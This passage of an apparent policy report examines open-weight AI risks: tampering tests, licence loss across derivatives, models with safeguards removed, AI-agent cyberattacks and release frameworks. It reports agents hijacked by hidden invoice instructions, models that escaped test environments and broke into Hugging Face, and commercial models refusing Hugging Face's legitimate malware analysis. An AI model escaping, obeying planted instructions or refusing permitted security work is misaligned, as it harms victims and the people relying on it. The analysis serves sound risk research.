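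Studies also differ in what they count as success. Hossain and colleagues show that four well-known defences each came with a largely different set of safety and ability tests. If a test measures only refusals, a broken model can also appear dangerous, because it may agree to any request but give little useful help. When the researchers lifted their limit on how much ability a model could lose, one attack on Qwen3-8B produced more answers that looked harmful but cut the model's general knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

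Tests of knowledge can also mislead because a model may score above chance without the relevant knowledge. WMDP-Bio offers four answers to each question, so random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed the items that three other models could answer correctly without seeing the question.

These differences affect the comparison between filtering and other safeguards. The figure of 10,000 steps for filtering comes from the team that built the filter, while the figure of several hundred for tamper-resistant training comes from outsiders. *TamperBench* doesn't resolve this because it tested refusal-based defences and not filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attacks on filtering and circuit breaking, so their ranking of the two is better supported than the number of steps. They have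 published their models, so other teams can check the result.

Few developers publish tests of whether their safeguards withstand tampering. A fair test would give the attacking team time, money and its own choice of attacks, including fine-tuning on harmless data. The team would tune each attack to the model, check that the tampered model still works, and compare it with an unprotected version subjected to the same attack. If the model is meant to run agents, the test would also include a search tool, since a model trained on filtered data may be safe only until it can look up what was removed.

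Test results would be more useful if they estimated roughly how much data, expertise and money someone would need to restore a dangerous ability, instead of the number of training steps. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs that estimate, and also needs to know whether an attacker could get the same ability more easily or cheaply by downloading another model.

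## Studies of how released models spread and change

Besides running tampering tests in a laboratory, researchers can study what people have done with published weights. Most of this work uses Hugging Face, where each model has a repository (a page with its files) and usually a model card. The counts below cover only what people chose to publish, because copies on private machines don't appear there.

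### Tracing a model's ancestry

*The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the adoption of open models, identifies derivatives by a tag in which the publisher names the parent model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used more kinds of evidence in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They listed all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. Their program read the tags, then searched the model cards for links, phrases such as "fine-tuned from" and names that suggest a compressed copy. It ignored models that a card mentioned only to compare test scores. It found 1,033,781 pairs of parent and derivative. There are fewer derivatives than pairs, because a model made by merging others has several parents.

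To check the program, the researchers had GPT-5 identify the parents of models in 417 repositories. The program found about 94% of the parents that GPT-5 identified, and about 94% of the program's answers matched GPT-5's. It did worse on repositories where GPT-5 found no parent, wrongly assigning one to about three in ten. Both relied on the same public documents, so neither would detect a parent that a publisher hides. This kind of tracing could not have revealed that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model.

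Derivatives account for a large share of use. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models received 21% of Hugging Face downloads, models with additional pre-training 16% and compressed copies 4%. Models modified two or more times received 7%.

### How use restrictions get lost

Some developers release models under licences that forbid uses such as surveillance or writing malware. When someone fine-tunes or compresses such a model, the new weights keep most of its abilities but carry no licence. The restriction stays visible only if whoever publishes the new version restates it.

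Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their program classed a licence as restrictive if it combined words of prohibition with named harms, or if it belonged to a known family of restrictive licences. On 200 labelled licence texts, 96% of those it marked as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones. The researchers then traced the descendants of 1,916 models that had use restrictions and no known parent for up to ten steps, which gave them 133,812 models.

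The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share = 0.5^(steps / 1.31).

At that rate, about 59% would still show it after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all had substantial losses.

A second analysis asked whether someone could work out from public documents which restrictions apply to a given derivative. It sorted the models into four groups:

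| Result | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Clear | The derivative and all its ancestors have licences that the program could classify, and they don't conflict |
| Contradictory | The derivative has a permissive licence, but an ancestor's licence requires its restrictions to pass to every copy |
| Missing | The derivative has no licence that the program could classify |
| Ambiguous | The derivative has a licence, but an ancestor's is missing, or someone merged restricted and unrestricted models |

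Xu and colleagues counted the first two groups as auditable because a reader can see what the documents require. After one step, 38% of models were auditable. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The researchers define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which 20% or fewer of the models are auditable. In this study, it was the seventh step.

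The term "horizon" makes the problem sound more distant than it is. One step from the original, 62% of derivatives already had no clear answer, and with a threshold of 40% the horizon would be a single step. Few downloads go to models many steps from their source, so the loss at the first step affects far more users than the loss at the seventh.

In another way the measure is too strict. It counts a derivative without its own licence as missing one, even if the derivative's page links to a parent with a clear licence that a careful reader could find. The restriction may also still be legally binding, since Xu and colleagues measured public evidence, not legal force.

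The invoice firm could easily download a compressed copy with no licence and not know that the original forbids automated financial decisions. A criminal would ignore the licence anyway, so keeping restrictions visible mainly helps honest users and anyone who later has to establish who was responsible for a harm.

Merging adds a smaller problem. Among 3,304 merged models, 6.6% of those with both restricted and unrestricted parents had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose classified parents were all restricted. Differences in repository age may explain part of this modest gap.

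Xu and colleagues also looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, to see whether all open projects lose their licence terms this way. They scored licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict) and followed packages that depend on strictly licensed ones. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. A Python package lists the packages it needs in a file that other programs can read, so its link to them survives. The comparison is only suggestive, because strict software licences mostly require people to share their changes on the same terms rather than forbid harmful uses.

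### What model cards and data records leave out

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, 425 had a stated licence, and 376 had safety-related information in their cards. Only 106 came with an acceptable use policy, which sets out forbidden uses.

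The safety figure is generous because the researchers searched for keywords, so a card that warns only that the model "may generate harmful content" can be counted even if it describes no test. Documentation depended mainly on the model's developer. Cards from Meta and Google mentioned safety more often than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Within the 500, a model's number of downloads was almost unrelated to how thorough its documentation was.

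A use policy may also be unenforceable. The popular Apache 2.0 licence gives everyone broad rights to use and change the model, which conflicts with a separate policy that forbids some uses. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could read only by following a link. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it. The developers of the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) partly address this problem by requiring people to accept the policy before they download the weights. The developers then have a record that the first user agreed, but no such record for anyone who gets a copy from that user.

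Chae and colleagues point out that the usual open-source licences for model weights don't cover where the training data came from or who may use it. People who hold rights in that data may therefore still make claims, which leaves the model's users with legal uncertainty.

The researchers add that developers rarely disclose in a standard way when they have trained a model on another model's output. A firm that doesn't know about that other model has no reason to look for traits inherited from it through subliminal learning.

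Better records are possible. The *Apertus 1.5* report identifies every training dataset by version, and all of them are public. But names alone are not enough, because a model card can name a fine-tuning dataset even if nobody knows who compiled it, checked it for errors or asked the people in it for permission.

### Testing before release

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers still rely largely on evaluation practices designed for closed models, which miss some risks of open weights. They proposed four standards and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

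The review came out in May 2026, after all of these releases, so the developers were not ignoring an agreed standard. The result shows that usual practice falls well short of what these researchers consider adequate, but it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

Data on derivatives supports the general point that testing the original model is not enough, since so many people use changed versions. Tse and colleagues separately recommend that developers consider the whole range of variants others might make, and that auditors get full access to the weights. They list eight kinds of change, from fine-tuning to merging. Testing each change alone, plus every ordered pair of two different changes, would take 8 + 8 × 7 = 64 combinations. With the 40 settings per attack that Hossain and colleagues used, that makes 2,560 tests for one model. Developers therefore have to choose which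 variants to test, and data on the changes people actually make could help.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Some people publish derivatives designed mainly to refuse fewer requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That is about 0.3% of the repositories Xu and colleagues had counted nine months earlier. Publishers apply these tags themselves, so the count leaves out altered models without the tags and includes any tagged models whose safeguards still partly work.

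The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched more widely. It looked for keywords in three languages and went through the repositories of known publishers, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest were:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
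| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Datasets for harmful training | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

Two-thirds of the 12,360 altered models are compressed copies, so the total overstates the variety available. Originals had an average of 2.4 copies each, often under other accounts or on other platforms, so deleting an original leaves its copies in place. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs states that copies of those models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

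Removing safeguards from open-weight models has become easier. A tool that automates the work came out in late 2025, and the number of new models released with their safeguards removed rose from about 89 a month before then to about 338 a month afterwards. The number of people or groups publishing them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

The number of altered models is a poor measure of the danger they pose. About 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop, while the strongest results in the cyber tests came from models like GLM-5.3, which have hundreds of billions. Stokel-Walker also found altered versions of leading 2026 models, and one of those might be more useful to an attacker than many small ones. Removing a model's safeguards also does not always work fully. 10a Labs cites Sokhansanj (2025), who found that such altered models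 complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend altered models. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often they were wrong. The malicious group is broad, since it includes content that merely exploits the lack of safeguards as well as hacking and fraud. The company counted nine repositories dedicated to generating malware. The applications had an average of about seven stars (a kind of bookmark) each, so most don't seem to be popular.

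New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, before the surge in altered models and at about the time such models became easier to install. The programmers building these applications may therefore care more about convenience than about having more models to choose from.

### What downloads say about harm

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. Nobody knows how many people downloaded it, because an automated system may download the same model many times.

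Suppose an altered model is downloaded 10,000 times, 7,000 by automated systems and 3,000 by people, 30 of whom intend to commit a crime. If 24 of those 30 could have removed the safeguards themselves or used another altered model, this copy gave 6 more people the means to try. The platform counts only total downloads, so it would show 10,000 whether all six gave up or one of them ran a fraud service with a thousand customers.

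People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as testing the security of their own network. The developer of one tool that removes safeguards told Stokel-Walker that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't mean that anyone will misuse it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he saw offering everyone a model without safeguards as different. The two views are compatible. How much harm the ready-made copies add depends on how many people want to do harm and couldn't have altered a model on their own. Neither tags nor download counts can measure that number.

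Research that traces a harm back to the tools used provides stronger evidence than download counts, which can't link a type of model to a real crime. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### Registries, signatures and watermarks

The simplest way to keep a derivative's history visible is for the platform to fill in missing licences. Xu and colleagues simulated two main versions of this. In one, a model without a recognisable licence inherits the strictest terms found among its ancestors. In the other, every such model must also have a declared licence, and the platform treats it as restricted if there is nothing to inherit. The table shows the average governance horizon over 500 simulated runs:

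| Share of unlabelled models covered | Inheritance only | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance has little effect at first because some families contain no model with a recognisable licence to pass on. One unlabelled model also makes the status of its descendants ambiguous. The results at 75% are very uncertain. Under mandatory declaration, the horizon ranges from 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which models the platform happened to cover.

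Mandatory declaration looks better partly because the simulation counts a model with an unknown history as resolved once the platform labels it restricted for that reason. The label doesn't establish the model's history, and a publisher can also declare the wrong licence.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend records that don't depend on each publisher's model card. A platform could keep a registry of every model's parents and inherited restrictions. Publishers could also sign a digital statement identifying the exact parent file, so anyone could later check the model's lineage. Honest publishers would find this useful, and a platform could refuse uploads without a signature. But a publisher who wants to hide a parent could still present the model as an original.

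Developers can watermark a model by putting a faint pattern into its weights that they can test for later. Unlike a licence, the watermark stays in the file when the model is copied. Xu and colleagues regard the technique as promising but immature. To be useful for tracing released models, a watermark would have to survive fine-tuning, compression, merging and deliberate attempts to erase it.

A model's output can also carry a watermark. The UK AI Security Institute says these watermarks can be removed but still help researchers study how AI-generated content spreads. Model forensics means trying to identify a model's origin without a watermark, for example by comparing its weights with those of known models. The institute expects the main obstacle to be getting distribution platforms to build forensics into their systems.

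Comparing weights would not detect that someone trained a model from scratch on another model's answers, because the two need not share any weights. Proving a model's ancestry also would not show what was in the later training data. The invoice firm might learn for certain that its model descends from GLM-5.3 and still not know whose records the last publisher used to fine-tune it.

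## Reported incidents

The tests described so far used simulated networks and synthetic data. Incident reports cover real organisations, but investigators usually see the victim's computers and not the attacker's. They may know exactly what the attacker took but still have to guess which model the attacker used.

### The British warning of November 2026

On 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with effects ranging from outages to attackers taking over systems. They blamed attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Johnson reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The frameworks are harnesses that security teams use to test their own networks.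 Illegal resellers sell access to closed models without the provider's permission.

The officials did not estimate how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so it is unclear whether restricting open weights or closing fraudulent accounts would prevent more attacks.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named ARTEX as the most prominent framework and listed five others. The agency found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its account is more credible than a security company's because it has no product to sell, but "a marked rise" does not quantify the increase.

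The timing of the rise in attacks doesn't show how much open-weight models contributed to it. On 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported record numbers of software patches but no comparable rise in attacks, although GLM-5.2 had been available since June. The free harness ARTEX came out in July, and GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August. Attacks rose after both releases, so ARTEX may have mattered as much as the better model.

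### Attacks with ARTEX

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes attackers who found online services that returned a record to anyone who supplied its identifier, then requested records in bulk. One of these services let customers check the progress of a loan.

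The security company CrowdStrike identified the harness from settings files and session histories on the attackers' servers. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) confirms that the attackers took data but does not identify them. Vehent, citing the broadcaster SBS, names DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the main model, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in supporting roles.

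Vehent warns that providers can't cut off attackers who run open-weight models privately, but he gives no evidence that these attackers ran DeepSeek that way. They could have used it through a hosting provider, which might have been able to stop them.

In a larger campaign, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days from 17 October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports the use of DeepSeek and another commercial model, which the company couldn't identify. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes the second model as a subscription service. The evidence of the attackers' methods is unusually direct because their server intermittently exposed its files, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts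 of the agents at work. The transcripts show a person stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese.

In one intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At the July prices in AISI's tests, these would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.5. If each of the 200 targets needed as many tokens, the totals would be about $3,300 and $238,000. A government could afford either, but a small criminal group might not be able to afford the higher total. The actual saving from using DeepSeek could be smaller, since resold access to Claude may cost less than the list price.

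Other reports give less detail about the model. Microsoft attributed a separate ARTEX campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state, which broke into organisations through a ConnectWise application that those organisations already trusted. In several cases the group gained privileged access in under three hours. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, finding and exploiting a flaw took 90 minutes, and CrowdStrike's analyst stressed that the attacker's instructions were rudimentary.

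*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) also describes a Kaspersky investigation of attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, then installed software that took its commands from a model on their own server. If the model really ran there, it was almost certainly open-weight, but the server could instead have run only a harness that sent requests to a provider elsewhere.

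### Who could have cut off access

Vehent also lists earlier cases. Together with the ARTEX campaigns, they show that different parties could have cut off an attacker's model:

| Case | Reported by | Model | Who could have cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware used against Ukraine, June 2025 | Google | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reached through Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Models installed in victims' cloud systems | Google | Open-weight | The victim or its cloud company |
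| A Chinese state-sponsored campaign | Anthropic | Anthropic's own closed model | Anthropic, which did |
| South Korean financial institutions | CrowdStrike and SBS | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Unclear |
| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike | DeepSeek and an unidentified subscription model | The second model's provider; unclear for DeepSeek |

The second case is the clearest example of private use. The attackers ran the model on the victim's computers, so no model provider saw their requests. The victim may also have paid for the computing.

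Hackers' conversations show that they are interested in using AI, but not what they have achieved with it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. In June, before ARTEX and GLM-5.3, a security consultant who had followed the forums told Axios that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks wasn't very good.

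The best-documented earlier harm involves image models rather than agents. People have used modified open-weight models, mentioned above, to make synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Because the images are themselves the harm, an investigator who finds one doesn't need to work out whether the harm would have happened without AI, as they would with a break-in. They would still need further evidence to link the image to a particular model.

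### The FBI's warnings

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and a wider warning on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Skinner also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

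Neither the word "numerous" nor the FBI's warning indicates how many attacks used open-weight models. The FBI's list of signs of ARTEX includes the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends when it contacts a website. ARTEX can run on open-weight or closed models, so these signs identify the harness but not the model. Attackers can also change the labels, and the FBI has seen some that include reassuring words such as "authorized".

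Counting copies of the harness is no better. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of them first seen after GitHub stopped hosting the software on 8 October. The takedown clearly didn't stop existing copies from spreading. But researchers and security teams run some of these panels, and publicity about the attacks probably led more researchers and security teams to set them up.

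The FBI issued its first alert while outages were affecting Microsoft 365 and US air traffic. Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that officials linked none of the outages to ARTEX or any cyberattack.

### Agents misled by data

The FBI's December warning also covers agents that read outside material, such as supplier invoices. Because this material may contain hidden instructions, the FBI advises that no system that reads it should be able to start a payment without a person's approval. The warning describes the invoice firm's situation almost exactly. However, the FBI cites no case, so the warning shows official concern but not that any company has lost money this way.

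A loss caused by a hijacked agent would be easy to misclassify. Suppose a firm's agent reads a hidden instruction in an invoice and pays a thief. The bookkeeper sees a payment to the wrong account, and the bank records an ordinary invoice fraud. To show that the agent was hijacked, someone would need the original invoice, the harness's log of what the model received and the exact version of the model. A firm that hosts its own model has no provider to keep logs, but it has the exact weights and can rerun the task.

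Errors in low-quality data are even less likely to appear in incident reports. If an agent pays an old account because a supplier register is out of date, staff will probably treat it as a bookkeeping mistake.

Planted material can also reach an agent through sources a firm has good reason to trust. On 16 November, according to Stanton, hackers used a flaw in the website service Optimizely to insert malicious code into sites associated with at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Equifax. He does not report that the code affected any agents, but limiting an agent to well-known sites would not have protected a firm from this kind of attack.

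Ungoverned data can also help an attacker's agent. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of a Greek government body's mail directory. The copy contained access keys that the organisation had apparently never replaced, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. Because the attack relied on accurate data and old keys that still worked, a better-governed training set would have made no difference.

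### Damage without an attacker

Closed models have also caused real-world harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI acknowledged that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. In the South China Morning Post opinion article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) argues from this case that closed models aren't inherently safer.

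OpenAI's admission is better evidence about the models involved than most of the outside attributions above, because the company was running them itself. Martin's September article reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

These cases show that an agent can do damage even when its weights are private, but they don't show that closed models do so more often than open-weight ones. The developers were deliberately testing hacking ability, which most customers never ask for. They also had test records that could reveal an incident and public reputations that gave them a reason to disclose it. A hobbyist whose open-weight agent used an exposed password to enter someone's server might not notice, and would have little reason to announce it.

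### How cases enter the record

Which attacks get reported depends on who can see them. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models and 1,000 with privately run open models. If providers detect and publish 10% of the closed-model attacks, 100 become known. If criminals leave their files exposed in 1% of the open-model attacks, 10 become known. Closed models would then seem ten times as dangerous, even though criminals used both equally. The real percentages are unknown, and investigators can sometimes identify the model in other ways.

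Careless attackers are also more likely to be caught. Much of what CrowdStrike knows about the ARTEX campaigns comes from servers the attackers failed to secure. The NCSC notes that current frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous activity on a network and that future ones might not. A fall in reported attacks could therefore mean that there are fewer attacks or that they have become harder to detect.

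Much of the evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. CrowdStrike's two figures for Vapor Panda's intrusions differ widely, though both may be correct because they measure different things. In its report, the company confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, under 5% of the targets. But it told CyberScoop that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence of a successful intrusion. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reported this as about 140 compromised organisations.

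Kapko also reports that CrowdStrike's count of attacks by AI agents rose from roughly 45 in September to 126 by 30 October. Some of that increase may come from better detection, since CrowdStrike had published its first findings on ARTEX on 7 October. In Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (2026), some firms say they have too much work and blame AI, but others disagree.

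Repeated coverage can make one finding look like several. The articles on Vapor Panda all rely on CrowdStrike, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike nor BleepingComputer, which also covered the campaign, cited confirmation from a victim or a government. Counting database entries can also mislead. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry, with an AI-generated summary, called *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). The entry is about a warning, so anyone who counts entries without separating incidents from hazards will count a forecast as an event.

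### What a small or a large risk would look like

A list of attacks that used open-weight models would be long even if those models added little harm. DeepSeek is cheap, so attackers have reason to choose it even when a closed model would also do the job. The two possibilities differ more in the following ways:

| Evidence | If open weights add little harm | If they add a lot | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
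| Attackers | Mostly groups that already had the skills | Many newcomers | Several established groups, some unidentified attackers |
| Targets | Much the same as before | Many that used to be too much work to attack | Vapor Panda's target list grew when it adopted ARTEX |
| Choice of model | Attackers do as well with resold closed models | Attackers depend on open models, often run privately | Often DeepSeek, sometimes with other models; rarely clear where it ran |
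| Total harm | Would be similar without open models | Would be much lower without them | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, with no breakdown by model |

The reports support the view that agents are making attacks faster and more numerous. They provide much less evidence about how many of these attacks would have failed or never happened without open weights. An attack on a known flaw that nobody has fixed does as much damage as an attack on a new one, so the attackers' reliance on old weaknesses doesn't settle this question either way.

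A few years without a rare disaster is weak evidence that the risk is acceptably low. If the chance of a major biological attack were 5% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of two years without one (0.95²). At 50% a year, that chance would be 25%. Two years without an attack would therefore be some evidence against a very high risk but almost none against a 5% risk, which could still be too high if the attack might kill thousands of people.

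## Laws and release policies for developers

Incident reports don't show how many attacks depended on open weights, so developers and governments have to make release rules without knowing this. Most existing rules call for developers to test or document a model, and few would stop anyone from publishing one.

### Options at the point of release

A developer with a finished model can do more than either publish the weights or keep them secret:

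| Option | What it could prevent | Main cost | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish without conditions | Nothing | Misuse that the developer can't stop | Yes, GLM-5.2 |
| Forbid some uses in the licence | Misuse by companies that obey licences | Legal uncertainty for honest users | Yes, Meta's Llama models |
| Remove some abilities, then publish | Misuse that needs those abilities, until someone restores them | A weaker model for defenders too | Yes, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
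| Give partners access first, then publish | Attacks on flaws that the partners fix in time | Delay | Yes, GLM-5.3 |
| Let only approved people download the weights | Casual misuse, until someone leaks a copy | Vetting, and the exclusion of people without credentials | Yes, Meta's first LLaMA models |
| Offer access only through a service | Changes to the weights and much anonymous use | No private or offline use | Yes, most leading US models |
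| Keep the model inside the company | All outside use, unless someone steals the weights | All outside benefits | Yes, usually while testing a model |

Release options between fully open and fully closed have a mixed record. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Llama models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Limiting downloads to approved users can also fail. Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to selected researchers in February 2023, but someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

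OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February, citing fears of misuse, and larger versions over the next nine months. Two graduate students released their own copy of the largest version in August, before OpenAI published the original in November. Their copy shows that a developer can delay access only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but GPT-2 was so weak by today's standards that this is poor evidence of what staged release would achieve now.

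Developers keep the most lasting control over a model when they provide access to it through a service. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But such restrictions can exclude legitimate users. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

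Özcan and her co-authors, from CFG, want developers to choose among such options according to demonstrated safety, and to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Tests could supply that evidence for a model with no dangerous abilities, but the rule would come close to a ban on opening the most capable models, because no safeguard in the weights has yet withstood determined tampering.

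### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published the most detailed proposal for deciding which option to use. Tse and colleagues designed it for open-weight models whose risky abilities approach or match those of the best models. It is voluntary, and it uses four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and what rules and oversight apply there. With open weights, this could be anything from a hospital to an unsupervised private computer.
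- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced group could get from the model after fine-tuning it, not how the original model behaves.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

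An earlier assessment by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), used only the first three factors. Those three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask developers to make an overall judgement rather than combine the factors in a formula.

They set lower danger thresholds for open weights because a closed provider can block some attackers after release. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for an attack, and society can absorb 40 successes. If a closed provider blocks 800 of them, up to 20% of the remaining 200 can succeed before the total exceeds 40. With open weights, all 1,000 can use the model, so the limit is 4%. An ability that would be tolerable in the closed model could therefore be too dangerous to publish. If better defences halved everyone's chance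 of success, the open model could be twice as capable, by this measure, before it reached the limit.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if others modify the model | Full publication of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by developers and hosting platforms | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, approval of individual users, or a hosted service while the developer considers publication |
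| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome in a field such as cyberattacks or biology | The developer suspends or postpones release |

The difficult cases are models in the yellow zone. The provider of a closed model in this zone would normally check users' identities and filter requests, but the developer of an open-weight model has to act before publishing the weights.

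The framework gives no numerical limits for the zones, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. They also scale testing to marginal risk, so a model that exceeds the best closed ones gets the most scrutiny and one well below them gets a lighter check. This can conflict with fixed red lines, because as closed models improve, a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 will eventually be far below the frontier, even if small firms are no better at defending themselves. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up and recommend reviewing thresholds periodically, but they let developers decide when.

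Three of the eight named contributors work for Z.ai, whose business includes publishing weights. The company therefore helped write a standard that people might use to judge its own releases, and it has an interest in leaving the final decision to developers. But its involvement also gives outsiders a reason to ask whether Z.ai itself runs the worst-case tests and gives auditors the full access that the framework calls for.

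Tse and colleagues deliberately exclude from their analysis the risk of loss of control, where a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot stop. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than closed release does. The best-documented escapes from tests were by closed models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, mentions that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's system.

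Tse and colleagues promise to add loss of control if future evidence shows that open release increases it, but omitting it now is still questionable. If a model misbehaves, owners of private copies may never report the problem, and nobody can recall those copies. The current lack of evidence may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of observing open models, which Tse and colleagues discuss at length elsewhere.

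### How the framework fits GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. It explained in the *GLM-5.3* model card that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai gave access first to vetted security partners, then more broadly, and published the weights on 28 August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner later gave feedback on the framework.

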